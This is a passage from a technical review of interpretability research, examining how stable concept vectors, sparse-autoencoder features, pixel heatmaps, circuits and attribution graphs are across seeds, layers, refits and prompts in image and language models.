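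In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant while the variance of the vector fell. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of that sensitivity. Suppose the error in $S(x)$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 random pictures, and so 0.01 with 10,000. A picture with a true sensitivity of 0.02 then gets the wrong sign about 42 per cent of the time with 100 random pictures and 2 per cent of the time with 10,000. If the true sensitivity is zero, positive and negative signs are equally likely in both cases.

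More pictures of the class would not solve this, because they all share the error of a single vector. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random pictures into several sets, fitting a vector to each and averaging the TCAV scores. With $s$ independent sets, the variance of the averaged score falls as $1/s$.

The theorem does not account for variation in the choice of concept pictures. The limit $\beta_\infty$ depends on these pictures, and a widely used collection has only about 50 per concept. A different set of 50 striped pictures, for example, would give a different limit, and adding more random pictures would not reveal the difference.

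### Different layers and probe datasets

The choice of layer can also change the answer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, ask when vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ in two layers are equivalent. If $f$ here stands for the part of the network between the layers, adding $v_1$ below must have the same effect as adding $v_2$ above, for every input:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

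They prove that this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus a function with period $v_1$, which is unlikely in a trained network. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, the vectors fitted in two layers matched better than random vectors, but even a vector optimised to match left some error.

Different layers can therefore give contradictory TCAV scores. The researchers generated a dataset, Elements, with pictures of shapes in various colours and textures. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although linear classifiers detected crosses in both layers with over 93 per cent accuracy.

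Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers disagree by checking whether each layer's TCAV score was above or below the average for random vectors. Their measure is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on a ResNet-50 with 16 concepts and 6 ImageNet classes, so on average about 92 and 93 per cent of the layers agreed. Even splits were rare, but 14 per cent of the ImageNet cases scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

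The probe dataset and the comparison pictures both affect what a vector represents. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* concludes that explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset. Wenkmann and Garreau cite it for the finding that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from two different probe datasets. In a melanoma classifier, vectors for medical concepts separated concept pictures from random ones with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy, so Nicolson and colleagues also used pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept for comparison.

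A concept vector can also encode a second concept. In one version of Elements, only triangles were red. The TCAV score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", although colour did not define the class. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour, so it probably did not use red. The attributions were consistent across images even though the vector labelled "red" did not represent red alone.

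Nicolson and colleagues fitted one vector to pictures with stripes on the left and another to pictures with stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand one often did no better than random vectors. This is the most relevant result for the 2018 claim, because it shows that a direction inside the network can be tied to a place in the picture. Its attribution could then vary with the position of a car's wheel, as a pixel's does. When the concept could appear anywhere in the probe pictures, the vectors were not tied to a location on average, though individual vectors sometimes were. Averaging the activations over positions before fitting, as De Santis and colleagues do, removes the dependence on location.

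### Dictionaries of features

Concept activation vectors require someone to choose the concept first. Dictionary learning instead extracts a list of candidates, the dictionary, from the activations themselves, as the sparse autoencoder did in the CLIP experiment:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j(x) = 0$$

Each $d_j$ is a candidate concept, usually called a feature, and $z_j(x)$ is its strength in this instance. A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder contains the dictionary. Training starts from random weights and adjusts both parts to reproduce the activations. A number called the seed determines the starting weights, so two seeds can lead to different dictionaries.

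*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to two different seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, they paired features across the two autoencoders to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

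Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 features met this test, as did 30 per cent of about 131,000 features in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of one dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features still had accurate descriptions, so features that were easy to interpret were not necessarily reproducible.

Paulo and Belrose think the earlier studies found more agreement partly because they used smaller dictionaries and a different autoencoder design. A ReLU autoencoder with a penalty on the total strength of its features was more stable than a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

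### What changes between dictionaries

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they measured the share of the other 95 autoencoders that had a similar feature. The average share was about 75 per cent. Roughly half of the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and a tenth recurred in at most 5 per cent.

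The unstable features, those that rarely recurred, also mattered less. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more. If attributions follow the same pattern, a class average will depend mostly on features that another seed would also find. The study did not compute attributions for a class, so this is only a reasonable guess.

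Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from one run, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. They reproduced this in a toy model with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. In the plane, each learned feature had about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, as in the two-unit example.

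This suggests scoring the region instead of its individual directions. In the formula of Chormai and colleagues, the columns of $U_k$ are the directions that represent concept $k$. Replacing $U_k$ with $U_k Q$, where $Q$ is any rotation, gives

$$(Q^\top U_k^\top a)^\top (Q^\top U_k^\top c) = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c) = R_k$$

so the relevance of the whole region does not change. In the two-unit example, the total is 2 on both instances, whichever directions one uses. The cost is detail, since a region that contains both "wheel" and "grille" would get one score for the two.

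Recurrence also distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. Few features of a GPT-2 with random weights recurred across seeds, although automatically generated descriptions of those features could still score well. Agreement between instances can be a weaker test of whether a network has been trained, especially near the output.

### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

Changing the type of autoencoder can make more features stable but worsen reconstruction. In GPT-2, 81 per cent of a ReLU autoencoder's features were stable, compared with 52 per cent for a TopK autoencoder that used about as many features at a time. However, the ReLU autoencoder explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK one. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the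 loss in reconstruction by pooling the features of several runs, keeping those that recurred most often and briefly training the result.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same instability in image networks, the source of most of the evidence on the 2018 claim. They matched the dictionaries of different runs and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched features. For DINOv2, the average was 0.54 with a TopK autoencoder. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where its best match had a similarity of 0.58.

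Their remedy restricts where features can lie. An ordinary autoencoder can put a feature anywhere in activation space, but an archetypal one builds it as a weighted average of real activations. To make this practical, the researchers first grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres. They also allowed each feature a small deviation:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Here $C$ contains the centres, each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the deviation. This raised stability to 0.93 and left the explained variance almost unchanged, at 89.3 compared with 89.5 per cent.

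Some of the improvement in stability may come from the starting point. In the published outline of the code, each feature starts at one of the centres instead of a random position, so if all runs used the same centres, they also started with the same dictionary. The archetypal features also identified known objects in artificial collages more accurately than TopK did, at about 95 per cent compared with about 82 per cent.

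### Heatmaps from retrained networks

Pixel attributions are easier to compare across retrained networks than concept attributions, because pixel 500 is the same pixel in every network and needs no matching. To measure how well pixel attributions agree, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, divided the training data into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out. For each picture, they compared the heatmap from the network that had not trained on it with the heatmaps from the four that had.

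The 2020 study measures only refit stability. It does not compare heatmaps of different pictures, partly because a feature's position varies between pictures, as Leino and colleagues noted in 2018, and partly because two heatmaps can highlight the same place for different reasons. Stable heatmaps need not highlight similar evidence throughout a class, such as the black fur around a panda's eyes, although the study suggests that they will. All five networks could rely on the eyes in one picture and the ears in another.

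The study's first score is

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar\delta}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average distance between heatmaps when both networks classify the picture correctly. On 50 ImageNet classes, it was 0.66 for RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and observes the output, 0.40 for the gradient and 0.36 for SmoothGrad. The study defines distance as 1 minus the absolute rank correlation, which cannot exceed 1, so no score should be below 0.5. The distances must have had some other scale, and the scores are useful only for ranking methods. Gradient times input scored 0.50, but Fel and colleagues warn that multiplying every heatmap by the same picture makes the heatmaps more alike.

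A second score, ReCo, measures how well the distance between two heatmaps separates cases where both networks are right from cases where only one is. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The researchers computed it on CIFAR-10 for ordinary networks and for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the input does. All the networks had an accuracy of about 78 per cent.

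| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The Lipschitz limit does not fully explain this, because it restricts the size of the gradient, while a rank correlation depends only on how the pixels are ordered. The design of the network can therefore make pixel attributions much more stable across refits without using concepts.

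### Networks that keep learning

A network can also change gradually in continual learning, where it learns new classes in stages and may start to use different evidence for the old ones. This is called explanation drift. For example, the network might still recognise a bird but rely on the foliage behind it instead of its beak. Some methods try to prevent drift by storing heatmaps for a few old pictures and penalising any change in them. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) point out in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* that this penalty preserves the mistake if a stored heatmap already highlights the foliage.

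Their method takes its targets from outside the network. As in *ConEx*, a segmentation model marks a list of described attributes for each class, such as "curved beak", in each stored picture. Training then rewards relevance inside the marked regions. Because total relevance is roughly equal to the class score $f_y$, the background receives about

$$f_y\,(1 - \rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the share inside the regions. With a class score of 10, raising that share from 60 to 80 per cent halves the background's relevance from 4 to 2. The effect disappears if the class score doubles, and Elisha and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test, since relevance is only approximately conserved.

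All pictures of a class share the same list of attributes, but each has its own marked regions, which fits the idea that one concept can appear in many places. However, the method merges the regions of all the attributes in a picture, so it does not ensure that a single attribute, such as the beak, receives a similar share of the attribution in each picture. It also trains the network towards agreement, so any agreement it produces is not evidence that ordinary networks behave this way.

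### Comparing instances with a fixed concept set

A comparison between instances can be valid even if chance affects how the concept set is fitted, because once the vector or dictionary is fixed, every car gets its scores from the same one. In the CLIP experiment, class rankings of 30,000 components worked almost as well as individual rankings. That result holds for those components even if another seed would have produced different ones.

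To test whether the result holds for other dictionaries, one could repeat the experiment with several seeds and compare the size of the gap, without matching any features. The studies of seed dependence above did not do this. The VGG16 experiment of Leino and colleagues used the network's own units, so only retraining the network could change its result.

The comparison fails if the concept set changes between instances. Fitting one "wheel" vector for side views and another for front views would mix differences between the vectors with differences between the cars. Trying many sets and reporting the one with the most agreement is also misleading, since the two-unit example can score 0.5 or 1 depending on the directions. A researcher who selects directions this way needs to test them on new instances and compare them with random directions selected in the same way.

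A claim that wheels matter similarly for most cars should hold for vectors fitted to different sets of wheel pictures, whereas the same claim about a particular direction needs only one fixed vector. If results from different layers contradict each other, the claim applies only to the layer measured, because each layer tests a different part of the network's computation.

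## Studies of language models: tokens and internal features across prompts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An input-level attribution scores each token of the prompt. The 2018 claim was about photographs, but the same reasoning applies to text. People can express the same meaning in different words, so the score of an internal unit that responds to the meaning might hold across prompts even if token scores do not.

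### Why token scores are hard to compare

Consider two prompts that most people would call paraphrases:

- **A:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- **B:** "John went to the shop with Mary and gave a drink to"

Prompts A and B should both continue with "Mary". If each word and the comma count as one token, A has 14 tokens and B has 12. "Mary" is the second token of A and the seventh of B, B has "shop" where A has "store", and the second "John" in A has no counterpart in B.

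Suppose an attribution explains the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" with the following invented scores. All other tokens score zero.

| Token | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 (position 2) | 3 (position 7) |
| First "John" | −1 (position 4) | 1 (position 1) |
| Second "John" | 2 (position 10) | No such token |

Comparing the prompts' scores position by position gives a cosine similarity of 0, because no position has a score in both. Comparing them word by word gives 1, because the two scores for "John" in A add up to 1, the same as in B. Matching the tokens by role, and counting the missing one as zero, gives 0.68. The measured agreement therefore depends heavily on the token alignment. If B were about Tom and Anna, the word-by-word similarity would also be 0, but the similarity by role would still be 0.68.

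Internal features are easier to compare because the model has the same list of features for every prompt. But a feature can be active at several tokens, so researchers often add up its scores over the prompt. In the example, adding up the scores for "John" turned partial agreement into perfect agreement. Some of the agreement between internal scores could therefore come from the summing, as with channels in image networks.

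### Circuits that depend on token position

The same problem affects circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them (called edges), that can perform a task largely on its own. The components are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

To score an edge, they run the model on a prompt and on a counterfactual prompt that calls for a different answer. One task uses "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. The counterfactual replaces 1741 with 1701. An edge is important if the output changes a lot when that edge alone carries its value from the counterfactual prompt. Testing every edge this way is slow, so a method called edge attribution patching estimates the change:

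$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of the component at the start of the edge on the two prompts. The gradient measures how a small change at the other end of the edge affects the output measure $M$.

Automatic methods usually add up an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that positive and negative scores can then cancel, and that an edge that matters slightly at many positions can outrank one that matters greatly at a single position.

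They measured the cancellation in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on prompts like A. They ranked the edges by sums that allowed cancellation, and again by sums of absolute scores. The two lists of the top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent, compared with only 3.9 per cent for lists made by the same method from different sets of prompts.

Scoring each position separately avoids these problems but requires aligned prompts. Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema, which divides every prompt into spans with the same roles. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fill the "subject" span, despite their different lengths. The method adds up an edge's scores within each span and then averages over prompts. On the task with years, circuits built with position taken into account had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and matched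 the model's behaviour about as well.

An internal component's importance can depend on which token it is processing. In a prompt that contains "John" twice, for example, an attention head might matter at the second "John" but not at the first. The head's average score could be consistent across sets of prompts only if the sets contain repeated names about equally often.

Schemas only work for prompts that contain the same spans in the same order. The pair of paraphrases illustrates this limitation, because "Mary" comes before "John" in A and after it in B. The choice of spans also affects the result. Haklay and colleagues had another language model write the schemas, and the resulting circuits were more faithful when the model was told which tokens had high gradient-based scores. It then separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-written schema did,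 instead of putting all four in one span as it did without the scores.

### How attribution graphs work

Attention heads and MLP blocks are too large to represent single concepts. An attribution graph traces an output through smaller features, which are closer to the internal units of the 2018 claim. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, build such graphs in four steps:

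1. Replace each MLP block with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the block's output as a sum of a few features.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
3. Hold the attention weights and other nonlinear parts at their values for this prompt. The rest of the computation is then linear, so the contribution of each feature to each later feature, and to the output, can be calculated directly.
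4. Keep the features that together account for 80 per cent of the effect on the output, then the edges that account for 95 per cent of the effect that remains.

For a layer with input $x$, the transcoder's approximation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its fixed direction and $b$ is a constant. Palit and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can also contribute directly to later layers. Otherwise, the graph might show one feature as several nodes in successive layers. The features come from training, as those of sparse autoencoders do, so another training run might produce different ones.

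Holding the attention weights fixed removes a source of instability that Wróbel and colleagues found in vision transformers, but the graph then cannot show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

Most attribution graphs explain the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues instead explain the score of a linear probe, a direction in a layer's activations that indicates whether a concept is present. They compute this direction by subtracting the average activations for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. Their graphs show, for example, why the model represents a text as toxic even if its next word is harmless.

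The choice of output strongly affects which features appear in a graph. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, the graphs for the probe and for the next token shared about 166 features on the same prompts. About 190 appeared only in the probe's graph and 347 only in the next token's, so the Jaccard index of the two graphs is only about 0.24.

Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next token. Removing those found only in the next token's graph changed every next token but hardly affected the toxicity score. Comparing attributions between prompts is therefore only meaningful if they explain the same output for each prompt.

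### A core of features shared across prompts

Palit and colleagues then tested whether a concept's graphs share features across prompts. They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using 100 prompts per concept. For each concept, they took 100 strongly active features and fitted a linear model that predicted the probe's score from which of these features appeared in each prompt's graph. They selected the features that best predicted the score, counted how often they appeared in the 100 graphs, and compared this rate with the rate expected for a random feature.

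The selected features appeared 6 to 20 times as often as a random feature at the layer where the probe's score rose most steeply, and 8 to 21 times as often at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The rest of each graph varied much more between prompts. Palit and colleagues conclude that different circuits for one concept share a stable core.

This supports the idea that some internal features carry over between wordings, but the ratios do not measure overlap. If a random feature appears in 1 per cent of the graphs, one that appears 21 times as often is still missing from 79 per cent. The selection also favours common features, because a feature present in only one or two prompts does little to predict the scores of the other prompts. A fairer test would select the features on one set of prompts and count them on another.

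The counts for individual features are easier to interpret. Two features that respond to insults and expletives each appeared in about half of the toxicity prompts, and the predicted score shifted by more than 17 points when either was active. A feature for comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs for simple recall. For truthfulness, three informative features each appeared in only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts.

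A feature can be common across prompts and help predict the probe's score without representing the concept. The sentiment prompts were 100 film reviews. One feature appeared in 87 of them and had the largest weight in the linear model for sentiment, yet it was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues think it detects the style of a film review. For toxicity, however, they describe the same feature as one of two that respond to expletives and slurs. The feature's label therefore depends on the prompts, as with the wavy-texture channel that could have been labeled "water".

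Language may also matter. Palit and colleagues describe one truthfulness feature as responding to proper names and academic institutions, but the examples that activate it include French names and French text. They did not test the same statements in two languages, so it is unclear how much of the shared core would remain after translation. They also did not test images.

The paper also reports a much higher overlap, a Jaccard index of about 0.9, between graphs for adjacent layers on a single prompt. It plots one representative prompt for each concept, so this figure is not evidence of agreement between prompts. Some of the overlap is expected because graphs for the probes at layers 14 and 15, for example, can both include any feature from the layers below. The average overlap between graphs for two different concepts, truthfulness and reasoning, stayed below 0.07 at every combination of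 layers.

### How much edge scores vary between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the spread of internal scores across prompts directly. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of replacing each edge's value with its value from the counterfactual prompt. If $Y(x, m)$ is the output measure for prompt $x$ when edge $e$ carries the value $m$, the score is

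$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, m_e(x')) - Y(x, m_e(x))$$

where $x'$ is the counterfactual prompt and $m_e(x)$ is the value that the edge normally carries on $x$. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half of its mean. With edge attribution patching, the faster estimate, it was often larger than the mean.

These figures can be converted into the consistency ratio $C$ used for the four-pixel example. For a single edge whose standard deviation is $v$ times its mean,

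$$C = \frac{1}{1 + v^2}$$

so the exact scores have a ratio of about 0.8 when $v$ is 0.5, and the estimated ones fall below 0.5 when $v$ exceeds 1. Much of the apparent inconsistency between prompts can therefore come from the attribution method. An edge is also not a concept, so these figures do not rule out more consistent scores for features that combine several edges. Méloux and colleagues did not measure token scores, which might vary more or less.

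They also tested how this variation affects the final circuits by repeating the search on altered sets of prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and measuring how much the circuits' edges overlapped.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Share of edges in common, for circuits of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling with replacement | 0.561 | 72% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% |
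| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 89% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is surprising because an average over a resampled dataset should vary about as much as one over a fresh dataset of the same size. The tests may have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. The paraphrasing test also left out subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks, because its prompts were so simple. The rows are therefore more useful as rough estimates than as a ranking of the three changes.

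Changing the settings could alter a circuit far more than changing the prompts. On the task with years, one change of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model gave a circuit that shared only 3 edges with the reference circuit. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, or 35 distinct edges in total, so their overlap was 3/35, or 0.086. Because they differ in size, the overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. Yet the two circuits failed to reproduce the model's answer about equally often, on 20 and 19 per cent of the prompts. Apparently, more than one set of edges can account for the same behaviour about equally well.

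For the task with names, the lowest overlap was 0.071, but this figure is less informative because the two circuits had 9 and 6 edges, with one in common, and both gave a different answer from the full model on 69 per cent of the prompts.

Some of this variation is avoidable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examine a widely used method that scores each edge by multiplying its total change in activation by its average gradient between the counterfactual and original prompts. They replace this score with conductance, which uses the change in activation at each step instead of the total.

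A simple case shows the difference. Let an input $\alpha$ go from 0 to 1, and let the output be the sum of two branches. One branch has activation $\alpha^2$ and adds the square of that activation to the output, so it contributes a change of 1. The other has activation $\alpha$ and contributes 0.8. The older score gives them 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses their order:

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}$$

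Conductance gives them the correct values, 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that it always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of this kind. They then took four sets of 1,000 prompts from a collection of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each set. The circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with the older score, and often more.

### Different templates, different circuits

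Differences between wordings remained even with a better score. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-task prompts, written in many sentence templates. The circuits fell into two clear groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

This is the strongest evidence here against a general claim that internal attributions are consistent across instances, because it compares individual prompts for what researchers usually treat as one task. However, some of the templates pose different problems. After "The book from the shelves", the verb must agree with the first noun, but after "The books that the student", it must agree with the second. A model could reasonably use different edges for each, just as a classifier could use different channels for the front and the side of a car.

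The result seems to conflict with the 0.799 for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues as finding that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. Averaging may partly explain the difference. Suppose a model uses one set of edges for half of the prompts and an equally strong set, with no edges in common, for the other half. The average over any large sample will then select both sets, so two large samples will give the same circuit even though about half of all pairs of prompts share no edges. The average retinal maps of different ethnic groups could agree for the same reason, even if individual maps did not.

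One known method for sentences like A is to find all the names, remove the repeated one and output the other. This method fails on B, a paraphrase of A in which neither name is repeated. Two prompts with the same meaning and answer can therefore require different computations, in which case their internal attributions should differ.

The differences can also cause interventions to fail. In one example, Wu and colleagues analysed one sentence and found a circuit they expected to encourage plural verbs. When they used that circuit to alter the model's behaviour on another sentence, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

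They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, which might have to reuse one circuit for all templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did the circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap between templates could therefore mean that the same components are involved in every task, which would make it less informative about any particular one.

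Tests on single prompts also need a suitable measure. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect and measure how far the result is from 1. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the error is 20, although the outputs differ by only 0.2. They found that extreme errors usually occurred when the full model's effect was this small. If the 2018 removal experiment were repeated on a language model with this kind of measure, a class-average ranking could look very poor on a few prompts for the same reason.

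### Scoring tokens and concepts in one model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that can attribute its output to tokens, concepts and training data. The researchers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents. During training, the model learns to predict these concepts as well as text. It routes its final prediction through the concepts and an additional channel for information that the library does not cover.

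The design avoids one weakness of the 2018 comparison, in which blacking out scattered pixels produced unnatural images. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so a missing token is a normal input for it. Removing tokens one by one should be a fairer test than removing pixels was.

The concepts come just before the final layer, which makes one kind of consistency automatic. If concept $k$ has strength $c_k(x)$ and a fixed direction $e_k$, it adds

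$$c_k(x)\; e_k^\top W_y$$

to the score of word $y$, where $W_y$ contains that word's weights. The influence of the concept's strength on the score is $e_k^\top W_y$, which is the same for every prompt. As in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, this agreement would exist even if the concept's label were wrong. The concept's contribution can still vary, because its strength depends on the prompt.

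Madsen and colleagues report that larger models predict the concepts more accurately, rely on them more for their output, and separate them better from the remaining information. In larger models, the concepts also match their human-readable labels more closely. These properties are useful, but they do not show whether attributions agree between prompts.

None of these five studies compares the consistency of token scores with that of feature scores on the same prompts, although another study may have. Some already have most of what such a comparison needs. Haklay and colleagues compute token scores and edge scores for the same tasks, but use the token scores only to choose spans. The graphs of Palit and colleagues include nodes for both input tokens and features, so one could measure how much the token nodes overlap across prompts and do the same for the features.

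A test on Steerling-8B could match the removal experiment more closely. Researchers could take several paraphrases of each request, rank the tokens by role and the concepts by contribution, and compare each prompt's rankings with the average. To separate meaning from wording, they would also need prompts that share most of their words but call for different answers. If the concept scores agreed as well between those prompts as between paraphrases, the agreement would not be due to meaning.
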